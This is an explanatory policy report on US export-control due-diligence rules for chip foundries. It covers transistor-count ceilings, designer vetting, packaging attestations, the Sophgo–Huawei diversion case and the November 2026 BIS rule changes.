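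Lawyers have also grouped the conditions differently. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* follows the rule's wording, in which a chip without HBM must also be under one of the higher ceilings. The law firm WSGR treats a transistor count below 30 billion and the absence of HBM as alternatives, with a separate second condition. The two groupings should give the same result for exports in 2027. In a year with no higher ceiling, WSGR's grouping could leave a chip without HBM with no clear limit. A foundry can avoid this problem by applying the 30 billion limit in those years.

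### Counting the transistors

The number that has to stay under the ceiling is the "aggregated approximated transistor count". BIS defines it as the sum of the approximated transistor counts of each advanced logic die "within the final package". Memory stacks do not count, and nor do logic dies from older, planar processes. For a single die,

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

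where the density is the number of transistors that the process *can* fit into a square millimetre. This matters because real chips fall well short of it. Designers leave room for wiring, and some kinds of circuit pack less tightly than others. BIS concedes that the result may be significantly higher than the true number, but a die that stays under the ceiling on this generous estimate is certain to stay under it in fact.

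As a second method for dies near the threshold, the foundry or packaging house may run standard design-verification software on the layout file to estimate the actual number of transistors, "both active and passive". This again raises the problem of contracts that forbid a foundry to analyse the file. Still, estimating the transistor count is much simpler than estimating speed, because the count does not depend on how the owner later runs the chip.

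The first method needs only the foundry's process data and the die's dimensions. The table shows the total die area at which a package reaches each limit. The densities are rounded from analysts' published estimates for TSMC's processes: about 30 million transistors per square millimetre at 16 nanometres, 90 million at 7 nanometres and 140 to 170 million at 5 nanometres. A foundry would use its own figures.

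| Process and assumed density (million per mm²) | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion | 50 billion (2023 red flag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm, 30 | 1,000 mm² | 1,167 mm² | 1,333 mm² | 1,667 mm² |
| 7 nm, 90 | 333 mm² | 389 mm² | 444 mm² | 556 mm² |
| 5 nm, 140 | 214 mm² | 250 mm² | 286 mm² | 357 mm² |
| 5 nm, 170 | 176 mm² | 206 mm² | 235 mm² | 294 mm² |

At 16 nanometres, no single die can reach the ceiling, because printing machines cannot expose more than about 858 square millimetres at once. Only a package with several dies can exceed it, so the foundry cannot tell from the die alone whether the finished package will exceed the ceiling. At 5 nanometres, a single die the size of a large laptop processor can reach it.

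The Ascend die measures 665.61 square millimetres and is made on a 7-nanometre process, so the first method gives about 60 billion transistors, twice the ceiling. A count from the layout would be lower. Nvidia's A100, an AI processor that TSMC makes on the same generation of process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, about 66 million per square millimetre. At that density, the Ascend die would have about 44 billion.

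The estimated 44 billion transistors would still be far above 30 billion, and above the 40 billion that BIS will allow from 2029 for a package without HBM. To fall below 30 billion, the die would need a density under 45 million transistors per square millimetre, half of what the process can achieve. But 44 billion is below the 50 billion in the 2023 red flag, so a foundry that had counted carefully might have cleared a one-die Ascend package under the old test, even knowing that it contained HBM. The 44 billion figure is an estimate based on another company's chip, but it illustrates why BIS thought the old threshold was too high.

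### False alarms

A broad presumption initially covers many harmless chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that foundries need an attestation for every logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, whether or not it is a controlled item. This includes phone, car and networking chips. Most of them are small enough to pass easily, but they still require paperwork.

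Large chips that do little AI arithmetic are harder to clear. A network switch or a server processor can hold more than 30 billion transistors and still have a low TPP, so the foundry can't use the routes based on transistor count. If the designer has approved or authorized status, its data sheet is enough. Otherwise, the foundry needs a licence or an exception, even though the chip would not be controlled under the performance formulas.

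How often this happens depends mostly on the designer. BIS put large designers such as Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek on its first approved list, and estimated that designers in places eligible for authorized status accounted for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. According to the BIS correction, the agency expected the whole rule to add 375 licence applications a year, which is few for an industry of this size. The burden falls on smaller firms without authorized status, which 이 describes as the main users of the transistor routes. More firms may come to depend on the transistor count when their temporary authorized status runs out.

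The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS in March 2025 for several exemptions. The broadest would have exempted every chip with fewer than ten billion transistors. The association argued that these chips are far below the red flag and unlikely to be used to train AI models. At the 7-nanometre density used above, the exemption would cover dies of up to about 111 square millimetres. If BIS was worried about small chips with HBM, the association was willing to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct die-to-die connection.

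The association also wanted to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of a prototype run. Each design typically yields a few hundred dies, and the association suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per run for each end user. It argued that the transistor count of each die is already fixed, but this does not address BIS's concern that somebody may put several dies into one package. The small volume is a much better reason for an exemption, because 600 dies are too few to equip a data centre. Huawei obtained at least two million. However, a prototype run may give the foundry its first look at a new customer's design, months before any large order, and an exemption would remove a useful opportunity to ask questions.

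The association also made two narrower requests. It asked BIS to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes and that come back to it after packaging. These chips have no outside customer, so there is little risk of a front company. It also asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors from the transistor count, since they do no computing and are in the layout only to keep the surface even during manufacture. This would not affect the first counting method, which uses only the area. It would lower the result of the second, where "active and passive" leaves open whether dummies count, and so move some borderline dies under the ceiling.

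The Bureau of Industry and Security has since tightened the presumption instead. The summary of its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no exemption for small chips, prototypes or test chips.

### Controlled chips under the ceiling

A transistor ceiling can also miss chips it should stop if a customer has a packaging house join several smaller dies. BIS therefore counts the transistors in the whole package, so two dies of 20 billion each count as 40 billion, even if each looks harmless alone. According to 이, the November 2026 change was also meant to stop Chinese-backed firms from splitting a design to keep the count down. The count depends on accurate information about the package, so an attestation for a bare die going to an unknown packaging house is worth very little.

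A small, efficient single die is harder to deal with, because its transistor count can be correct and the chip still controlled. Half an Ascend die would measure 333 square millimetres and have just under 30 billion transistors at the 7-nanometre density above. If its speed also halved, it would have a TPP of about 3,040 and a performance density of 9.1. The formulas would place it in 3A090.a even though it passes the transistor count test.

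Better designs widen the gap. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,840, or 198 per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, above even the higher of the two limits. A chip with ten billion would have a TPP of about 1,980 on roughly a hundred square millimetres, again enough for 3A090.a. So the industry association's proposed exemption could also have covered some controlled chips. Real designs do not scale down this neatly, because parts such as memory connections take up space whatever the size of the chip, but the margin is wide enough that the conclusion still holds.

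BIS judged that a package under the transistor ceiling is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. This is reasonable for chips sold to train large models, because buyers want big processors with a lot of fast memory, and a firm that used eight small chips in place of one H100 would lose time moving data between them. The judgment is less convincing as a claim about 3A090.a, because the density condition also applies to small chips. A foundry that relies on the transistor count alone may miss small chips that meet this condition.

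The higher transistor ceilings for chips without HBM raise the same difficulty, because Huawei now has a processor, the 950PR, that probably doesn't use HBM. For now, such a chip would still exceed the ceiling. Even at the 7-nanometre density, the 950PR's two dies, about 400 square millimetres each, would together have 72 billion transistors.

An attestation below the ceiling only removes the presumption. A chip whose real performance puts it in 3A090.a is still controlled, and a foundry that knows the real performance cannot use the attested count as a defense. The foundry can also quickly check the customer's claimed TPP by dividing it by the die area, since it already has both figures. For the Ascend die, a claim low enough to fall outside both categories would imply a performance density of less than 3.2, compared with about 6 for the A100 on the same generation of process.

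A low figure does not prove that the customer is lying, because a switch chip or a general-purpose processor would also produce one. The foundry should then ask the design house for a convincing account of what all the silicon on the die does, and for evidence that it has the engineers and customers for such a product.

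## Vetting the design house that places the order

The simplest way for a foundry to overcome the presumption that an advanced die is a controlled AI chip is to accept the designer's own performance figures. BIS allows this only for approved and authorized designers. Approved designers are on a public list of companies that US officials have vetted. Authorized designers have not been vetted this way but meet certain conditions. In both cases, the foundry relies on its customer's honesty.

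### Approved designers

BIS published its first list of 33 approved designers with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. It includes companies that sell AI processors, such as Nvidia and AMD, and internet companies that design chips for their own data centres, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. It also includes less obvious names, such as the aircraft maker Boeing and the payments company Block. Seven of the 33 are headquartered outside the United States: Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony. No mainland Chinese firms are on the list, as The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) pointed out.

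The End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that also decides who goes on the Entity List, chose these companies. It considered their export licensing records, any doubts about who owned them, and where their headquarters and main operations were. It also considered how long they had been buying advanced chips and whether they could prevent diversion.

A design house that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, a written answer on how the export rules apply to it. It must disclose its owners, explain how it keeps records and certify that it will comply with the conditions. The committee then reviews its compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and the export controls of its home country. It may also require a visit by officials. The applicant must promptly report any material change, before and after approval, and BIS can suspend or revoke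 its status. A company that BIS turns down faces no new licence requirement and can still be approved later. BIS included this assurance so that companies would not be afraid to apply.

BIS is less clear about who can apply. In one passage, it describes applicants as designers that plan to produce chips in category 3A090.a. In another, it allows applications from any company that has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. A maker of large network switches, which may never produce a controlled AI chip, clearly fits only the second description.

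A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country is ineligible, however good its record. BIS reasons that such a company may come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information to get restricted chips made. The rule treats an honest Chinese designer of phone chips the same as a front company, but the committee would have difficulty telling them apart. A Chinese company's past honesty is weak evidence of how it would respond to pressure from its own government.

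It is also unclear whether approval of a packaging house covers its subsidiaries. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule does not specify this, and asked BIS to include the wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US packaging houses and designers, wherever they are. It argued that the parent is responsible for their compliance anyway, and that foreign competitors would take any business they lost. This argument is reasonable for a subsidiary in Germany or Japan, but one in China could face the same pressure that BIS cited for excluding Chinese companies.

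BIS requires foundries to continue technical and customer checks on chip designers even after they are approved. These checks matter partly because some approved designers, including Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, also design custom chips for other companies. The approved designer can vouch for such a chip's performance, but the foundry still has to find out who will receive it.

### Authorized designers

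A list of 33 companies leaves out most of the world's chip designers. BIS therefore created authorized status, which a design house can hold without going before the committee. The January 2025 rule set these conditions:

- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two US lists made up largely of allies and members of international export control arrangements.
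- It is not located in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters in one.
- It agrees to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry must pass on to BIS.

BIS argued that companies in the countries on these lists are less likely to misstate what their chips can do, because their governments share the US interest in preventing diversion. That is probably true of most of them, but the people behind a front company can choose where to register it, and they have good reason to pick a country whose companies foundries trust. The parent-company condition stops an openly owned subsidiary of a Chinese firm. It is less useful for vetting a company owned by individuals, which may have no corporate parent.

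BIS's explanation is inconsistent about where the designer must be located. One passage requires it to have its "headquarters" in an eligible place, while another requires only that it be "in" one. A Singaporean design house with an office in Taiwan would fail the first test but might pass the second. A foundry can satisfy both by applying the headquarters test.

Design-service firms, which take other companies' chips through to production, need particularly careful vetting. Authorized status belongs to the chip's designer, who may not be the company that signs the order. If a Taiwanese service firm brings in a circuit that a client designed, or did only the final layout, the foundry should find out who the client is before it relies on the service firm's status.

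### The December 2026 deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant this arrangement to be temporary. Under the original rule, from 13 April 2026 a designer could be authorized only if it had also applied for approval, and its status would end 180 days after it applied. Six days before that date, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process their applications. The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule does not mention a further postponement.

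BIS's 2025 explanation counts the 180-day limit from the date of application, so a designer that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps its status until 29 June 2027, while one that applied on 1 October loses it on 30 March. A designer that applied before 4 July has used up its 180 days before the new requirement begins. The April notice can be read as giving all applicants the same deadline, 180 days after 31 December. Until BIS settles the point, a foundry should plan around the earlier of the two dates for each customer.

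The two documents also differ on later applicants. Under the 2025 explanation, any eligible designer that applies after the changeover gets 180 days of authorized status. According to the April notice, BIS must *receive* applications by 31 December. The April amendment replaced only the date in the regulation itself, which suggests that later applicants still get their 180 days. If the December deadline does apply to them, a company founded in 2027 might be unable to hold authorized status at all.

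BIS expected the postponement to produce 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers. It does not say how the two figures are related, but if all 75 requests were applications for approval, only about a quarter would succeed.

### The vetting form and the quarterly reports

For each authorized designer, the foundry has to complete a customer-vetting form, which BIS published as supplement no. 2 to part 743 of the export regulations. BIS calls the questions good practice for any company that needs to know its customer. They cover four subjects:

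- **Legitimacy.** These questions test whether the designer is a genuine business. A foundry can compare the answers with company registers, tax records, premises, staff and products already on sale.
- **Restricted-party lists.** The foundry checks the designer's name against the Consolidated Screening List, a combined US government list that includes the Entity List.
- **Other parties.** The foundry also has to screen the other companies in the transaction. Depending on the order, these might include a packaging house, a shipping agent and the buyer of the finished chips.
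- **General warning signs.** BIS gives two examples: an order that names a freight forwarder as the final destination, and a party that appears to be paying too much.

Overpayment is a warning sign because a restricted buyer has few other suppliers and may accept a price that an ordinary customer would negotiate down. Naming a freight forwarder as the destination is another, because a forwarder only moves goods and the real recipient remains unknown.

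A "Yes" counts as a red flag unless the foundry can resolve it, and the foundry has to investigate a red flag further before it proceeds. Some "Yes" answers have innocent explanations, such as a customer sharing a name with a listed company or a clerk writing the shipping agent's address in the wrong box. The foundry should keep the evidence that resolved the question along with the answer, because US law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

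The form's main weakness is that a false "No" raises no red flag. The foundry can check some answers against public records, but it usually depends on the customer to identify the other parties, and it cannot screen a company it doesn't know about. BIS warns that the questions do not cover every check a foundry should make.

The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report, which gives the designer's contact details and lists the chips the designer bought that are in 3A090.a or presumed to be. For each type of chip, the report includes the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity. The quarters end on the last day of January, April, July and October, and each report is due by the end of the following month. The first covered 31 January to 30 April 2025. BIS gave the job to foundries because there are many designers but only a few foundries that can make such chips.

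These reports arrive too late to stop the shipments they cover, since a foundry does not have to report a 1 November sale to BIS until 28 February. But they can reveal a pattern in time to stop later orders. If a front company ordered two million dies over two years, for example, the reports would show an average of 250,000 a quarter. BIS can also add up a designer's purchases from several foundries, each of which knows only its own sales.

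The reporting requirement, however, covers only authorized designers, so the reports omit a designer that overcomes the presumption through a transistor count alone. Reports also stop once a designer becomes approved, although BIS can require new reports on an approved company that causes concern.

### Checks beyond the form

Comparing the size of an order with the customer's business is probably the most useful additional check, because the foundry knows how many wafers a company is buying even if the company hides who its real client is.

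If a design house normally spends between a quarter and half of its revenue on wafers, a $500 million order would support $1 billion to $2 billion in sales. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. Cambricon, the best-known listed Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $160 million) in 2024. Even spread over two years, Sophgo's wafers would have cost more per year than Cambricon's total 2024 revenue.

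By CSIS's count, Huawei obtained about twice as many dies as the number of H20 processors Nvidia shipped to China in 2024. A much smaller company that orders dies on that scale should be able to name the server makers and data centres that will buy its chips. The foundry can then contact those buyers using contact details it found independently.

Comparing orders with sales works less well for a company that is growing quickly. A start-up may have no sales yet still have a good reason to order a large quantity, such as a contract with a cloud company. The foundry should ask to see the contract and confirm it with the buyer. It should ask again whenever orders grow much faster than the customer's documented sales, because a front company may start with a modest order.

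A second check is to trace the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. The foundry follows each shareholding upwards until it reaches individuals, a government body or a company with widely held shares. It also looks for shareholders who appear to be acting for someone else, and for directors, addresses or staff that the customer has in common with a restricted firm. If the foundry cannot identify a company's owners because the jurisdiction keeps ownership records secret, the customer can supply the missing documents or the foundry can decline the order.

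The source of a design house's money can reveal a connection to a restricted firm that the share register does not show. A small design house can rarely pay for hundreds of millions of dollars of wafers from its own funds. A foundry can ask for bank records that show who provided the money, and treat a payment or guarantee from an unexplained third party as a reason to stop the order.

A foundry can also look for evidence in the chip's design. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend die before the 2020 restrictions, so it was already familiar with an earlier Huawei AI processor when Sophgo's orders arrived. Where its contracts allow, a foundry could compare new layouts with designs from former customers that are now restricted. Engineers often reuse circuit blocks, so a close match would justify asking the new customer where the blocks came from. Even without a match, the foundry can ask to meet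 the engineers who designed the chip and discuss it in detail.

According to The Straits Times, TSMC's guidance after the November 2026 rule requires closer scrutiny of customers' operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging houses and shipping routes. It also covers orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. BIS's conditions for authorized status treat some of these places as low risk.

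The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule similarly requires foreign foundries to investigate whether their customers are under direct or indirect "ownership or control" from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The requirement is part of the rule's new restrictions on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. Control is a broader test than ownership, since someone can direct a company without holding any of its shares.

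### How these checks would have worked on Sophgo

Sophgo could not use either status today because it is a Chinese company. Its case is still a useful test of the vetting form and the additional checks, because the next front company may set up in a country where it would be eligible. The table assumes that TSMC had applied the form and all the checks when Sophgo placed its orders.

| Question | True answer for Sophgo | Could a false answer have passed? |
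|---|---|---|
| Is the customer a genuine chip designer? | Yes, it sold processors of its own | No false answer needed |
| Is the customer on the Entity List? | No | No false answer needed |
| Is another party to the order on the list? | Yes, Huawei | Yes, by leaving Huawei out |
| Is anyone overpaying? | Unclear | The foundry judges this from its own prices |
| Is the customer's parent in China? | Yes | Unlikely, since company registers would show it |
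| Does Huawei own the customer? | Not as far as is publicly known | No false answer needed |
| Do the customer's sales explain the volume? | Very unlikely | Only with false contracts or accounts |

The vetting form alone would probably not have stopped Sophgo. It was an established designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines, so its answers to questions about its legitimacy would have raised little suspicion. A search of the Entity List would have found nothing, because BIS did not add Sophgo until January 2025, after the diversion had come to light. The question about other parties would have identified Huawei only if Sophgo had answered truthfully.

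TSMC knew what Sophgo paid per wafer and could have compared it with what similar customers paid. Outsiders would have learned little from the price, because estimates of it vary too widely to show whether Sophgo overpaid.

The most promising way to catch the order was to check who would buy that many dies. To pass this check, Sophgo would have had to name false buyers for around two million large AI dies and get them to confirm the story, which is much harder than leaving a name off a form. A restricted firm can recruit a second company to pose as a buyer, but each additional company has its own records and owners for the foundry to check.

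A Chinese customer also had a motive to understate a chip's performance, so a foundry that doubted Sophgo's sales would have had good reason to doubt its performance figures too.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

BIS has tried to make the Entity List harder to avoid with its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. BIS explained in the Federal Register that the restrictions apply automatically to any company in which listed parties together hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If Huawei owned 30% of a design house and another listed company owned 20%, the design house would be restricted.

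The rule also applies through chains of companies. If Huawei owned half of company A, and A owned half of company B, both A and B would be restricted. Huawei's economic share of B would be only 25%, but B would still be restricted because A would count as a restricted owner. A foundry therefore needs the share register of each company in the chain.

The rule is still suspended. It would have returned automatically in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the rule's return may depend on trade negotiations as much as on evidence of diversion. A foundry that already collects ownership records will be ready if the rule takes effect again, but one that waits until January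 to start will find it hard to prepare.

BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would save companies 245 licence applications. This suggests the rule would generate little paperwork for the government. The estimate does not include the work of identifying owners, which companies would have to do even when they found no restricted shareholder and needed no licence.

Even in full force, the rule covers only ownership. A design house that is 49% owned by a restricted firm would stay below the threshold if no other restricted party held shares. A front company may share no ownership with its client and need only a private agreement to resell the dies. A perfect search of Sophgo's share register might have found nothing wrong.

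Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch more affiliates but would not solve this problem. A foundry has to look for control through contracts, money and people, and for evidence of where the chips go after delivery. The Affiliates Rule is still useful against a cheaper and simpler form of evasion, in which a listed company sets up an openly owned subsidiary under a new name.

### The cost to new and small designers

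All these checks favour companies with a history. The committee's criteria for the first approved list included a long record of buying advanced chips and a record of complying with US export controls. A start-up cannot have either. BIS does accept applications from companies with "credible plans" to design chips, but it does not say what makes a plan credible.

The 180-day limit also means that a new designer's authorized status could expire between its prototype and its main order. A new designer usually makes a prototype, tests it and corrects mistakes before ordering in volume, and each run at an advanced foundry takes around three months. If BIS has not decided on the application before the status expires, the foundry needs another way to overcome the presumption.

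How serious this is depends on the chip and on where the company is. A Taiwanese or German start-up with a small chip can still use the transistor count, but it needs approval or a licence if its package exceeds the ceiling. Most of the burden therefore falls on start-ups that make large processors, whose chips would also be the most valuable to a restricted buyer.

Small designers in Southeast Asia and Brazil are worse off because the November 2026 rule withdraws the transistor routes from designers located in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or with an ultimate parent there. None of the five countries belongs to the groups that qualify for authorized status, so a designer headquartered there must get approved or have the foundry obtain a licence. This applies even to a small chip with no plausible use in AI, if the foundry makes it on an advanced process.

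The same rule has affected ordinary Chinese designers more abruptly. The Straits Times reported that TSMC had told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers will generally have to use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the change threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. Some of these designers will have done nothing wrong, but the change also closes a route that relied on the foundry to vet Chinese customers itself. According to The Straits Times, some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

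BIS expected the postponed deadline to add 20 approved designers and allowed 385 hours for their paperwork, which looks modest at about 19 hours each. But this estimate doesn't include the harm that delays can cause. A large company can ship other products while officials consider its application, but a start-up with one chip may run out of money. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster, and small designers in the five newly restricted countries have the most reason to do so.

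Foundries could reduce the burden by matching their checks to the size of the order. For a prototype run of a few hundred dies, they could confirm the customer's identity, owners and basic business plan. They could then require confirmed buyers and proof of funding before starting volume production. A start-up could gather this evidence while testing its prototype, and a front company would face the strictest checks before it had received enough dies to be much use to its client.

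## Checking the packaging and deciding which orders need a licence

A foundry that has vetted its customer still has to find out what will happen to the dies after they leave the factory. From January 2025, BIS let foundries clear a die by the number of transistors in the finished package, if the foundry or an approved packaging house packaged it and confirmed the number. In November 2026, BIS withdrew this option for designers in China and many other countries, and TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments within days.

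### Why bare dies are hard to control

If a foundry ships bare dies to a packaging house it doesn't know, it can't tell how many dies will go into each package, whether they will be packaged with HBM, or whether they will end up in the product its customer described.

Bare dies are also easy to move. Foundries usually ship wafers in boxes of 25, and a wafer holds about 80 dies of the Ascend's size, so a box holds about 2,000 dies. At a yield of 50%, the two million working dies in CSIS's count would have fit in about 2,000 boxes. A customs officer who opened a box would see patterned silicon with no brand name or specifications.

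A finished processor is easier to check because its dies and memory stacks are fixed in place and an inspector can run it and measure its speed. A buyer would have great difficulty taking the package apart and rebuilding it to add memory or another die.

Many legitimate designers have foundries ship bare dies to their own packaging contractors, often because those contractors are cheaper or have spare capacity. Refusing to ship bare dies would avoid the problem but also block these orders, so BIS allowed the shipments to continue and set conditions on who packages the dies.

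### The two packaging attestations

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that BIS was worried about designers who misrepresented both the performance and the intended use of their chips. For designers without approved or authorized status, the January 2025 rule relies on the company that does the packaging instead. It offers two ways to overcome the presumption that a die is a controlled AI chip:

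- **Foundry attestation.** The foundry packages the die itself, at a site outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms the transistor count.
- **Packaging-house attestation.** A packaging house on BIS's approved list packages the die and confirms the count.

Either company attests that the whole package has fewer than 30 billion transistors in total or, if the package has no HBM, that the total is below one of the higher ceilings. The attestation does not cover the chip's speed or who will use it.

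A foundry does not have to be on an approved list to use the foundry attestation. The approved list of packaging houses has 24 companies, according to the Korean technology journalist 이. Six are Korean, including Samsung and the smaller contractors Nepes and LB Semicon. A designer whose usual contractor is not on the list has to switch to one that is, let the foundry do the packaging, or have the foundry apply for a licence.

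The table shows which facts each company can establish for itself.

| Fact | Foundry that only ships wafers | Packaging house | Foundry that also packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Yes | Only by asking the foundry | Yes |
| Area of each die | Yes | Yes, by measuring it | Yes |
| Number of dies in the package | No | Yes | Yes |
| Presence of HBM | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final user | No | No | No |

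The foundry attestation is the stronger of the two because the foundry has all the technical facts itself. A packaging house can measure a die's area, but it needs the foundry's density figure to calculate the transistor count. If the package contains dies from a second foundry, the packaging house needs that foundry's figures too.

A foundry that relies on a packaging house's attestation should get it directly from the packaging house, since a customer could alter or invent the document. The foundry should also send the wafers straight to the approved site. If the customer collects them first, the foundry can't be sure that all of them arrive.

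The attestation covers the contents of a package but not the number of packages, so some dies could go elsewhere without making the attestation false. A foundry can look for missing dies by comparing what it shipped with what the packaging house produced. Suppose it ships 1,000 wafers with 80 dies each, and 60% of the dies work. The 48,000 working dies are enough for 24,000 packages with two dies each. If the packaging house delivers only 18,000 finished chips, 12,000 dies are missing. CSIS's sources reported the same loss rate, a quarter, for the 910C, so the shortfall alone is not suspicious. But the packaging house should then have 6,000 failed packages, or records of destroying them. If it has instead sent 12,000 loose dies back to the customer, the foundry should stop shipments until it knows where they went.

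### The doubt over the rule's legal force

A foundry that must presume a die is a controlled AI chip needs a licence only if another provision requires one for that kind of chip, based on where it is going or who will receive it. The controls of 2022 and 2023 already required a licence for China. For most other countries, the requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, one day before the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It required a licence to send the most capable AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Under the two rules together, a foundry needed a licence to ship an advanced die to an unvetted designer in any country unless it could overcome the presumption.

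In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations. A foundry with an unvetted customer in Malaysia could then argue that it had to presume the customer's die was an AI chip but no longer needed a licence to ship one there. On this reading, the presumption had no effect in much of the world.

BIS's actions suggest it did not accept that reading. In April 2026, a Federal Register notice extended the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approval. Only designers in Taiwan and certain other countries, mostly US allies, can be authorized, and most of them would have little use for the status if foundries could ship to them without a licence. This evidence is not conclusive, because the status also helps when a foundry ships an allied designer's chips to China.

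BIS settled part of the question on 31 May 2026 with guidance on companies headquartered in China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. According to a press release from the House Select Committee on China (*Moolenaar*, 2026), the guidance confirmed that restrictions on companies located in or controlled from China remained in place. An openly Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia therefore still needed a licence. The guidance did not settle whether a foundry needed a licence to supply a Malaysian company with no declared Chinese parent, which is how a front company would present itself.

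Representative John Moolenaar raised this gap in a letter of 6 August 2026 to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to the House Select Committee on China, he suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to exports from foundries, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging houses.

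Moolenaar wrote in the letter that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the Foundry Due Diligence Rule since it took effect, and that many companies already believed the worldwide requirement was still in force. He worried that others would decide it was not, or would use that view as a defence if BIS tried to punish them. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule.

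Moolenaar used the Sophgo case to show what was at stake, but the doubt about the AI Diffusion Rule mattered for front companies based outside China, not for Sophgo. As a Chinese company, Sophgo would have needed a licence for the Ascend die under the older controls, whatever happened to the rule.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Most of it concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that providing such access was not subject to export controls. The rule calls AI chips "super intelligence" or "SI" chips because a recent executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

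For foundries and packaging houses, the main change is that BIS closed both packaging attestations to many designers. According to 이, a foundry can no longer use either attestation if the designer is located in one of the following places or has its ultimate parent there:

- Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, including China;
- Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries that raise national security or missile concerns, such as Russia;
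- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

These designers can now overcome the presumption only with a data sheet from an approved or authorized designer. A Chinese company can't be either, so a foundry now needs a licence to send it any logic die, however small, made at 16 nanometres or below, unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

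News reports describe the closed route differently. The Straits Times reported that TSMC used to check a Chinese chip's computing power, while *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that BIS had scrapped an exemption for chips designed for uses such as smartphones. The January 2025 rule had no specific exemption for phone chips, which passed because they had few enough transistors and a suitable company packaged them.

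BIS kept much of the existing system. Designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Europe and most other places outside the listed groups can still use both attestations, and approved and authorized designers keep their status. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule when it repealed the rest. One is the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for AI chips, so a Taiwanese die stays subject to US regulations wherever it goes. The other is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a licence exception for certain shipments between companies that develop and make chips. This exception could become more important because foundries send dies to packaging plants in Malaysia and Singapore, and AI chips going to either country now need a licence.

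If front companies move to other countries, the Secretary of Commerce can add those countries to the list of five after consulting other officials, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls.

### Front companies in countries without a licence requirement

Suppose a front company in the Philippines orders a die as large as the Ascend's. The packaging attestations are open to the company, because the Philippines is not among the five countries or in the listed country groups, but they won't help because the die has about 60 billion transistors by the area method, twice the basic ceiling. The company can't be authorized, because the Philippines is not in an eligible country group, and to become approved it would have to disclose its owners to US officials. The foundry must therefore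 presume that the die is a controlled AI chip. Whether it needs a licence to ship the die to the Philippines depends on whether any worldwide requirement still exists.

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the repeal of the worldwide requirement among the rule's main changes, and its summary does not mention a replacement. But *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이진경, 2026) reported that the rule also added a requirement for foundries and packaging houses to get a licence to export certain advanced chips to any country if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorized.

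These accounts are compatible if BIS replaced the general requirement, which applied to everyone who sold AI chips, with a narrower one for foundries and packaging houses. Moolenaar had proposed this in August. It would also explain why BIS kept the packaging attestations for designers in countries like the Philippines. Without the narrower requirement, those designers would need the attestations mainly for chips going on to China or another restricted destination.

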